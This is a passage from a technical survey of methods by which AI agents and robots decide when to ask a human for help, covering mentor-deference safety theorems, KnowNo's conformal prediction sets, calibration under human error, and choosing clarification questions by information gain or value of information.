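1. It draws one possible world and one possible mentor policy at random, according to its current beliefs.
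2. It calculates the reward that this mentor would earn in this world.
3. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds the worst-case reward of its own best plan by more than a random positive margin. It also defers if its own best plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks at any given step approaches zero. This doesn't limit the total number of questions, because if the probability were 1/t at step t, it would approach zero but the expected total would grow without bound.

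Their safety theorem applies to any event E that has never happened before. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to a world identical to the real one except that all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. If w is 0.001, for example, β must be at least 0.99999 to guarantee a probability of 99%.

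The proof relies on that alternative world. Until E happens, it fits the agent's observations exactly as well as the real world does, so the evidence can't count against it. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this world in its set, and any plan that causes E at once has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan, or asks the mentor if it has no better one. The designers don't have to anticipate E, but E must be simple enough for the agent's list of worlds to represent. The main drawback is that the calculations are intractable except for very simple lists of worlds.

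### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent acts or asks a mentor at each step, depending only on how familiar the situation is. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

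The main assumption, called local generalization, is that advice from one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Using the mentor's advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the rate of questions falls to zero, the agent's regret can approach 1 in the worst case, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections, each with its own right action. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so if there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk of catastrophe, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

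Gulati and colleagues cite this work for its proof that, in general, agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe. It also proves that an agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Formally, the class must have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, both of which measure how many different patterns of actions it can produce. The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and shifts weight towards policies that match the answers. Before taking the action a policy recommends, it also looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one.

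The random questions limit how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits how much harm each difference can do. Together they make total regret shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is again the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

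The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe, but a robot also has to get something done, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this case, where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn which is which by exploring before committing to one, but a mentor can tell it.

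The proof has three steps. The first takes a standard learning method that sees the right action every time and shows that it still works if it sees the right action only when it asks. The second adds the distance check to limit catastrophic mistakes. The third shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This step splits the lost reward into the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent does reach. A guarantee against catastrophe limits both.

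Regret and the number of questions now both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If situations vary along one dimension, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Five dimensions would require about 316,000, and a realistic description of a kitchen would need many more than five dimensions. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but it might ask most of the time for as long as it is in use. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it needs a perfect measure of how familiar a situation is. They suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of questions.

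They also compare their theorem with two guarantees from 2019, one by Maillard and co-authors and one by Kosoy. Both assume a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every state. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can learn to act optimally even from a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

### What the theorems assume about the mentor

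All of these results assume that the agent gets an answer whenever it asks. They differ in their other assumptions and in what goes wrong when those don't hold. For Li and colleagues' learner, the "mentor" in the table is whoever supplies the correct output.

| Result | Mentor absent | Mentor wrong or unsafe | Mentor inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Predictions stay accurate, but the limit on "I don't know"s fails | One wrong answer can rule out the true hypothesis, so accuracy fails | Contradictory answers can rule out every hypothesis |
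| Cohen and Hutter | The safety guarantee fails when all the agent's own plans have a worst-case reward of zero | The mentor may cause the catastrophe, and the theorem doesn't stop the agent from repeating it | Matching the mentor's reward can fail if the agent's list of policies leaves out the mentor's; the safety proof still works |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | The agent has to guess in unfamiliar situations, so the limit on regret fails | The limit on regret holds, but the agent may be as unsafe as the mentor | Old answers no longer predict new ones, so the limit on regret fails |

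A regret guarantee can mean little if the mentor is only fairly safe, as the third row shows. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000. An agent that did equally badly would have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

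Neither their agent nor Li and colleagues' learner estimates how good the mentor is. Cohen and Hutter's agent does, in a sense, because it learns how the mentor behaves and asks when it expects that behaviour to earn more reward than its own plans. But it doesn't estimate whether the mentor will respond, and the safety proof doesn't use its beliefs about the mentor's policy. In all three cases, the safety or accuracy guarantee doesn't require a model of the answerer, but only because the designer has already found a suitable answerer.

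The consistency assumption causes a problem for ambiguous instructions. In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor has a fixed policy with one action for each situation. Suppose Ana and Ben both say "put the bowl in the microwave" in the same kitchen, but Ana means the plastic bowl and Ben means the metal one. Unless the description of the situation includes who is speaking, the same input has two right answers. The distance check won't help, because the robot has seen this kitchen many times. Under Chow's rule, the robot would ask if it gave each bowl a probability near 0.5. The familiarity trigger therefore works better for unfamiliar situations than for ambiguous tasks.

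An absent mentor is the hardest case to fix. Plaut and colleagues mention it as a problem for future work, and Liaw and Plaut let the agent stop. Stopping is enough in the kitchen, where the soup can wait until someone comes home. But if the car's passenger has fallen asleep before the road splits, the car can't safely stop and nobody will answer, so it has to take the exit it rates as more likely to be correct.

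## Prediction sets with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past examples with known right answers, so it doesn't need the accurate probabilities that Chow's rule depends on. If a model tends to be confident when it is wrong, the agent asks more often to compensate. Ren and colleagues used this method in a robot planner called KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". A user picks a success rate, such as 85%, and the robot asks for help often enough to reach it. This works with any language model, but only if the person asked always answers correctly.

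### From an instruction to a list of options

KnowNo turns each instruction into a multiple-choice question:

1. A language model receives a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes. It writes four different actions the robot could take next.
2. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model has to name the right option with a single letter. The program records the probability that the model gives to each letter from A to E, and uses these probabilities as scores.

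Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids penalizing long sentences, which usually have lower probabilities than short ones even if both describe sensible actions. In a simulation where instructions were vague about numbers ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help in every trial when Ren and colleagues calibrated it on sentence probabilities, and in 79% of trials when they used letters.

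### Choosing the threshold

For the next step, calibration, Ren and colleagues sampled 400 scenarios for each experiment and labelled the right option in each, which took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks. For every scenario they computed a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model rated the right option as unlikely.

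Let N be the number of scenarios and ε the failure rate the user will accept. The designer sorts the N scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is q̂, the prediction set for a new instruction contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. The robot acts if the set holds exactly one option, and otherwise asks.

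Suppose a designer has nine labelled scenarios and wants a success rate of 80%. The model's probabilities for the right options were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Then k is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth-lowest nonconformity score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are in the set and the robot asks which one. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl is in the set and the robot goes ahead. The robot takes the wording of its question from the set, which lists the options the person has to choose between.

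The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps below, between and above their scores. In eight of those gaps it is no higher than the eighth-lowest score, so the right option is in the set. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

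Stricter targets need more data. For a 90% target, the designer would take the ninth score, the threshold would drop to 0.10, and the robot would also ask in the second case. For 95%, the designer would need the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the set would have to include every option and the robot would always ask.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and an unlucky draw can give a lower success rate. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating to a higher rate than the user's target. With 400 scenarios, a designer has to aim for about 89% to be 99% sure of getting at least 85%.

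Even then, the rate is an average over instructions. If clear and ambiguous instructions were equally common, a robot could reach 85% by succeeding on 99% of the clear ones and 71% of the ambiguous ones. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a person asks the robot to "put the soda in the drawer" when there are two sodas and two drawers. The prediction set contains only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot doesn't ask. That option happens to be right, but Ren and colleagues attribute the robot's confidence about the drawer to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

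The average also counts every mistake equally, however much harm it does. For agents that operate phone apps, *CORA* (2026) instead limits the rate of harmful actions the agent carries out, rather than the rate at which its prediction sets miss the right action.

### Tasks with several steps

An 85% guarantee at each step isn't enough for a long task. If the steps were independent, a robot would get all ten steps of a ten-step task right only about 20% of the time. But they aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which calibration at each step doesn't guarantee calibration over the whole task.

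KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and scores each one by the lowest probability the model gives to the right action at any step. If a task involves sorting three items and the model gives the right actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the task's score is 0.4. The designer uses the same formula as before to get one threshold from these scores, and the robot applies it at every step. If the least likely of the right actions meets the threshold, the others do too. The sets therefore contain the right action at every step in at least 1 − ε of tasks, and the robot doesn't have to see the whole task in advance. But a few hard steps in the calibration tasks lower the threshold for every step, so the robot also asks more often at easy ones.

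### The 2023 experiments

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulation with PaLM-2L, a Google language model. A robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions that were vague about an object's name, its position or the number of objects. With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the other methods. The robot asked for help in 18% of trials when names were vague and in 69% when positions were vague.

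They then used two real robots. The first, with a target success rate of 75%, sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. The second, with a target of 85%, worked in an office kitchen, and its tasks included the one with the two bowls. The comparison method adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a cut-off, which Ren and colleagues tuned in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

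| Robot and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, comparison method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, comparison method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The kitchen robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. KnowNo's guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. Yuan and colleagues drop that assumption.

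When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. Conformal prediction is supposed to maintain the success rate with a weaker model by asking the person more questions.

In 100 kitchen tasks, the robot asked about 67 questions and got about 25 more plans right than it would have without help. Most of the other 42 or so questions probably made no difference, because the robot had already guessed right.

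### What the proof needs from the person

The argument about ranks doesn't involve the person being asked. It shows only that the set usually contains the right option, so Ren and colleagues need one more step to show that the robot usually succeeds. They consider three cases. If the set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If it contains the right option and others, the robot asks, and the proof assumes that the person always picks the right one. If the right option is missing, the task fails, but this happens with probability at most ε.

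If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person has to supply the missing action. In tasks with several steps, they also have to answer correctly every time, because the calibration data contain only situations that follow from right actions. A wrong answer at the first step puts the robot in a situation that the guarantee doesn't cover.

For long tasks with several acceptable actions, the proof requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest. KnowNo therefore lists the options in that order and asks for the first acceptable one. If Coke is at the top of the list and either drink would do, someone who picks Sprite has answered truthfully, but the guarantee no longer covers the rest of the task.

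Later systems often still assume a perfect answerer. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) passes a language model's hardest questions to a human expert and assumes that the expert can answer them all instantly and perfectly.

### A weaker guarantee for fallible people

Part of the guarantee survives if people make mistakes. In a one-step task, the robot can choose the wrong plan in only two ways: the right option is missing from the set, or the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

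P(failure) ≤ ε + h × w.

Here h is the help rate and w is the share of questions that people answer wrongly or not at all. For the kitchen robot, ε is 0.15 and h is 0.67. If w were 0.1, the limit on failure would be 0.15 + 0.067 = 0.217, and the guaranteed success rate would fall from 0.85 to about 0.78.

This limit is slightly pessimistic, because a wrong answer does no further harm if the right option was missing. If people were wrong equally often whether or not the right option was offered, the guaranteed rate would be between 0.78 and 0.80. But w has to be the error rate on the questions the robot asks, and these may well be harder than average.

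Asking can still be worthwhile when people are quite unreliable. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of tasks with perfect help and 62% with none. Each 1% of questions that people answer wrong would lower the 87% by at most 0.67 percentage points, so asking is better than never asking as long as people get fewer than about 37% of the questions wrong.

A designer can also try to make up for the lost success by setting a stricter target. If w is 0.10, calibrating for 95% is always enough for a true success rate of 85%, because even a robot that asked every time would fail in at most 5% + 10% = 15% of tasks. If w is 0.20, a stricter target may not work, because it makes the robot ask more often, and a robot that asks every time can't succeed in more than 80% of tasks. Beyond some point, a stricter target makes the robot less successful, because it replaces fairly safe guesses with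 unreliable answers.

Errors add up in longer tasks, where the average number of questions per task replaces h in the formula. If the sorting robot takes one step for each of its three items and asks at 58% of steps, it asks an average of 1.74 questions per task. If 10% of the answers are wrong, its guaranteed success rate falls from 0.75 to about 0.58.

The corrected guarantee needs only one number about people, the error rate w, which makes it a level-three answerer model. Under the formula, a designer can improve the result by having the robot ask less often or by accounting for errors in the answers.

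### Asking less often

If the model's scores equal the true probabilities, KnowNo's sets have the smallest average size that any method can achieve with the same coverage. This doesn't necessarily minimize the number of questions the robot asks. Suppose one method gives a set of two options for each of ten instructions. Its average set size is 2, and the robot asks ten times. Another method gives a single option for seven of the instructions and five options for each of the other three. Its average set size is 2.2, but the robot asks only three times. The first method is better by KnowNo's criterion, though most people would probably prefer the second.

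Ren and colleagues left this problem to future work. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) addresses it with a score that puts a large penalty on going from one option to two and a small penalty on each option in the set. In tests on image classification and multiple-choice questions, this score increased the share of single-option sets, sometimes by more than 20%, with little effect on average set size.

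Counting questions still doesn't measure the effort of answering them, since choosing between two bowls is quicker than reading through five similar plans. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes a related criticism of the whole field, arguing that researchers prioritize coverage over properties that users of the sets may care about more, such as the losses that result from their decisions.

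Another way to ask the user fewer questions is to consult a second model first. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) does this when translating instructions into logical formulas for robots. If the first model's set contains several options, a second model produces its own set, and the program asks the user only if more than one option appears in both. This can lower coverage. If each set misses the right option 5% of the time, the overlap can miss it up to 10% of the time.

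A designer can also train the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a term to the usual training objective that penalizes the most probable wrong option by the amount its probability exceeds the threshold. The penalty applies only if the right option is already in the set, so the model first learns to include the right option and then to exclude wrong ones. Because the model changes during training, the program recalculates the threshold at regular intervals.

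The CoFineLLM experiments used a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to control an agent in a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. With a 95% target, the agent asked for help on 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% after CoFineLLM training. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%, and the success rate stayed at 98.7%. With an 85% target, the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, but with a 96% target it fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

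These experiments assume that the person always picks the right action. Most of the missions are clear, such as "pick up the yellow ball", so most of the questions that CoFineLLM removes probably arose because the model hadn't learned the tasks well enough, not because the tasks were ambiguous. More training can fix some of this, but it can't determine which bowl the person means when an instruction fits two equally well.

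In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) study agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, such as "enter the second door". They found that standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target when it treated every step as a separate example. For one navigation model, DUET, a 90% target gave only 85.4% coverage per step, with an average of 2.6 options per set. Their method, episode-normalized conformal prediction, records one score per route, the score of its worst step, much as KnowNo does. It also divides each score by 2 minus the model's highest probability, which lets more options into the set when the model is unsure. Coverage rose to 96.5%, but the average set grew to 6.7 options.

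With sets that large, asking whenever more than one option is left means asking most of the time. Feliren and colleagues therefore let the agent act on its best guess unless the set exceeded a chosen size:

| When DUET asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

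The size limit is a practical way to balance the number of questions against the success rate, but it loses KnowNo's guarantee, because an agent that acts on its best guess out of eight options may well choose a wrong one even when the right one is in the set. Feliren and colleagues also chose the limits after seeing the test results, and the program that answered the agent's questions knew the whole route and never made a mistake. In buildings that the navigation model hadn't seen in training, the share of routes with the right action in every set fell below the target in most of their tests.

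### Allowing for wrong answers

The other approach is to include people's mistakes in the calibration. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect calibration data from the people in its home, who would tell it what they meant. A designer could also record how these people answer the robot's questions, then look for a threshold at which the robot and the person together succeed often enough. This is harder than ordinary calibration. Conformal risk control, which extends the method from coverage to other kinds of error, requires the error rate to move in one direction as the sets grow, but when people make mistakes, the failure rate first falls and then rises.

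Any such calibration describes the average answerer in the data. Suppose the robot asked its calibration questions of Ben, who is wrong 5% of the time, and Ana, who is wrong 40% of the time. If Ben answered six out of every seven, the average error rate is 10%, and the kitchen robot's guaranteed success rate is 0.78. If Ben goes on holiday and Ana answers everything, the rate falls to about 0.58. By the calculation above, the robot might do better by never asking. Its prediction sets would not reveal the change, because the instructions and the bowls are the same as before.

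Calibrating on one person's judgement has a similar limit. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings of a robot and flags unsafe behaviour. The resulting warning system catches a chosen share of the future cases that person would flag, but it also learns to miss any danger they overlook.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) explicitly allows for human error. A person proposes a set of possible answers, and an AI model then removes some and adds others. The method uses one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for answers they left out. The designer calibrates the first on past cases where the person's set contained the right answer, and the second on cases where it didn't. This gives separate guarantees for how often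 the final set keeps a right answer the person proposed and how often it adds one they missed.

The researchers tested the method on blurry photographs that many volunteers had sorted into 16 categories. At the highest noise level, the two most popular labels for each photograph included the right one 80% of the time. The researchers set the thresholds to keep the right label in 95% of those cases and add it in 70% of the others, which should give a coverage of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. The measured coverage was 90%, and the average set shrank from 2 labels to 1.49. Sets from the AI model alone averaged 1.65 labels at similar coverage.

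This solves only part of the robot's problem. If Ana says "the metal one" and the method puts the plastic bowl back in the set, the robot still has two options and has to ask again or guess. The thresholds also depend on people behaving as they did during calibration. Noorani and colleagues point out that they may not, because people who work with an AI model learn where it is strong and adjust what they propose.

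Their online version corrects its thresholds as it goes. After each case, it loosens the threshold if the set missed the right answer and tightens it slightly if it didn't. With a target of 10% misses and a step size of 0.05, a miss loosens the threshold by 0.045 and a success tightens it by 0.005, so the two balance when one case in ten is a miss. This works no matter how people change, but it works slowly. Their formula guarantees a miss rate within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 relevant cases, but only within about 21 points after 100. A household robot that asks a few questions a day would need months or years to collect 1,000 cases.

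Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the online method to whole conversations, again without any assumptions about how people behave. Users can decide what counts as harm, such as the AI model dropping a correct answer that the person proposed at any point in the conversation. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) deals with an expert who gives feedback only some of the time and whose behaviour changes. Its method requests more feedback when it detects a change. Because it treats the expert's actions as correct, it can adapt when the expert changes their mind but can't detect the expert's mistakes.

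*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) covers whom to ask, which KnowNo does not address. It uses the prediction set for each case to choose a group of experts, and this gives more accurate classifications than simpler ways of choosing them.

Both of Noorani and colleagues' online methods must be given the right answer after each case, whatever the person said. That is realistic in medicine, where a later test may confirm a diagnosis. It is much harder for ambiguous instructions because, as *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes in discussing KnowNo, the robot can't verify which reading the user means. If Ana asks the robot to heat the plastic bowl and then misspeaks when it checks with her, it will find out about the mistake only if she notices and corrects it.

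## Choosing a question by the information it should bring

KnowNo's robot asks about whichever options are left in the prediction set. But an agent can often choose between several questions. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch "my bowl" from a cupboard that holds four equally likely ones: red plastic, blue plastic, red metal and blue metal. The robot could ask about the colour, the material or whether it's one particular bowl. Many methods pick the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty, measured in bits. The measure goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on how much information an experiment provides.

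### Where the person enters the formula

Let θ be the person's goal, A their answer to a question, and H entropy. Expected information gain is the agent's uncertainty about the goal now, minus its average uncertainty after hearing the answer:

EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | A)]

Bayes' rule gives a second way to write this. For any goal and answer,

P(θ | A) / P(θ) = P(A | θ) / P(A).

Taking logarithms and averaging over all goals and answers turns the left side into the formula above. The right side becomes

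EIG = H(A) − E[H(A | θ)].

H(A) is the agent's uncertainty about the answer it will hear. H(A | θ) is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the agent knew the person's goal, θ. Both depend on a model of the answerer, P(A | θ), which is the probability that someone with goal θ gives answer A.

If the designer assumes that everyone answers correctly, the goal determines the answer and E[H(A | θ)] is zero. The agent then only has to ask the question whose answer it can least predict, which it can choose using only its beliefs about the goal. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume truthful answers, which has this effect.

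In the cupboard example, "Is it plastic?" divides the four bowls in half. Its information gain depends on who answers:

| Answerer | H(A) | E[H(A given θ)] | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Replies "don't know" half the time | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

Wrong answers remove more information than missing ones because the robot can't tell which replies to ignore. A 20% error rate removes almost three-quarters of the information, while answering "don't know" half the time removes only half. A robot that looked only at H(A) would rate the person who often doesn't know as the most informative of the three, because their replies are the hardest to predict.

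### When errors don't change the ranking

The robot may still be able to choose the best question without knowing how reliable the person is. Suppose the right answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability p, and the person gets every such question wrong at the same rate e. The robot hears "yes" with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which differs from one half by

(1 − 2e)(p − ½).

E[H(A | θ)] is the same for every question, so the ranking depends only on H(A), which is higher the closer the chance of hearing "yes" is to one half. Errors shrink every question's distance from one half by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same unless the error rate is exactly 50%, when no question gives any information.

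For example, "Is it the red metal one?" brings 0.81 bits if the answer is always correct, compared with 1 bit for "Is it plastic?". If 20% of answers are wrong, the gains fall to 0.21 and 0.28 bits, but asking about plastic is still better. "Don't know" answers at a constant rate also leave the ranking unchanged, because they multiply every gain by the same fraction.

The robot can therefore use the task alone to choose which question to ask, if all its yes/no questions are equally hard to answer. Whether it should ask at all also depends on how often the person answers wrongly. If a question were worth asking only when it was expected to bring more than 0.5 bits, asking about plastic would be worthwhile with a perfect answerer but not with one who is wrong 20% of the time.

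The ranking can change when some questions are harder to answer than others. Suppose two of the bowls hold slightly more than half a litre and two slightly less. "Does it hold more than half a litre?" also divides the four bowls in half, but most people would have to guess. If people always answer "Is it the red metal one?" correctly, that question is better once they answer the volume question wrong more than about 3% of the time.

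### Questions that people can't answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing them two possible movements and asking which is better. In one example, a robot has to learn how fast the person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. A robot that chooses its question to halve the possibilities would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

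By the formula from Freedman and colleagues, this question yields only about 0.007 bits, assuming that each metre per second away from the preferred speed lowers utility by one unit and that the person's rationality parameter β is 1. Most people would then pick the better option only about 55% of the time. Under the same assumptions, asking about 2.5 or 7.5 metres per second yields about 0.74 bits. H(A) is exactly 1 bit for both questions, so the whole difference comes from how easily people can answer.

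Many earlier robots chose questions by volume removal, which is meant to rule out the most possible goals. It scores a question by 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the probability the robot gives to each answer. With K options, the squared probabilities add up to at least 1/K, so the score can't exceed 1 − 1/K. A question that offers K identical options reaches this maximum because the person picks each one with probability 1/K, whatever they want. But the robot learns nothing from the reply, so the information gain is zero.

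A useful question can also get the top score of one half, if half of the possible goals clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other. Volume removal can't distinguish this question from one with identical options. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search often stops at other, more informative questions before it finds the supposed best one.

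They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and throwing objects into baskets, with 100 random sets of preferences. Information gain learned the preferences faster in all four, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers further. This option still helped the information-gain method when the smallest difference a simulated person could notice was unknown and varied from person to person.

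The researchers also ran user studies with 15 people on the driving and throwing simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from information gain. The studies were small, but this preference suggests that easier questions also helped the robot learn.

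The method still needs no record of any individual. It uses one formula for everyone, which assumes that people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. The robot can work out how close the options are from the goals it is considering. This is a level-three answerer model that gives different error rates for different questions. It doesn't account for other kinds of difficulty, such as someone not knowing how much their bowl holds. Bıyık and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the accuracy of this model.

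They also give a rule for when to stop, which is when every question's information gain is less than the penalty for asking it. Their proof relies on a question bringing no more information later than it would now. That holds on average for a list of questions fixed in advance, but not always when the next question depends on the last answer.

Suppose the robot gives three bowls probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, can ask only yes/no questions, and incurs a penalty of 0.5 bits for each. The best question, "Is it the first one?", brings only 0.47 bits, so under the rule the robot stops without asking. But if the answer is "no", a second question brings a full bit. Asking the second question only when it is needed gives an expected gain of 0.57 bits for an expected penalty of 0.55, so the robot should have asked.

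A follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), acknowledges that information gain lacks a guarantee given in the 2019 paper, that choosing the best question one at a time would come close to the best possible sequence. It also proves that, under its model of how people demonstrate tasks, a robot learns at least as much by watching demonstrations first and then asking questions as it does in the reverse order. The robot can then aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

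### Information that changes the outcome

Information gain gives equal weight to all uncertainty about the goal. Suppose the kitchen robot is 65% sure that the person wants the plastic bowl heated, and has no idea whether they want its handle to face left or right. If the goal includes both details, asking about the handle brings 1 bit and asking about the bowl brings 0.93, so the robot would ask about the handle even if the person barely cares which way it faces.

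Value of information avoids this by measuring how much an answer should improve the outcome. The agent calculates the expected result of its best action after each possible answer, averages these results, and subtracts the expected result of its best action now. With the usual penalties of 1 for the right bowl and 11 for the wrong one, the expected penalty is 4.5 for acting now and 1 for acting on a perfect answer. The answer is therefore worth 3.5, slightly more than the penalty of 3 for asking. Asking which way to turn the handle is worth nothing if turning it the wrong way has no penalty.

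The ranking result for equal error rates doesn't carry over to value of information. Suppose the robot is also 90% sure that it should take the lid off, and either mistake about the lid has a penalty of 40. If the person always answers correctly, the lid question is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4, more than the bowl question's 3.5. If the person answers each question wrongly 20% of the time, the bowl question is still worth 1.5, but the lid question is worth nothing, because the robot would take the lid off whatever the person said. Even after hearing "leave it on", it would be 69% sure that the lid should come off. An agent that ranks questions by their value therefore needs an estimate of reliability even when all questions are equally hard.

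But the robot can rule out some questions without estimating what the person knows, because no answer can be worth more than perfect information. If the robot is 80% sure about the bowl, perfect information is worth 2, which is less than the penalty for asking. It therefore shouldn't ask anyone about the bowl, however reliable they are.

Gulati and colleagues trace value of information to work by Howard in 1966 and note that Rao and Daumé used it to rank clarification questions in 2018. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to decide when language-model agents should ask questions, in four settings ranging from a guessing game to medical diagnosis. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in all four, with a lead of up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty.

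### REVOIR: simulating the reply before asking

A language model can't list every goal a person might have, so it has to approximate these calculations. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR. When answering ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. The model writes up to five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
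2. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it plays the user and writes a reply.
3. After each simulated reply, the model updates its weights, drafts the answer it would now give, and scores how well the draft serves each possible meaning.
4. The program averages these scores for each question and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

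In symbols, the value of asking is

V(ask) = E[V(act after the reply) − C(question) − C(reply)],

and the agent asks when V(ask) is greater than V(act). The user sets the costs C by choosing word limits. In the main tests, a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 were free, and the cost then rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

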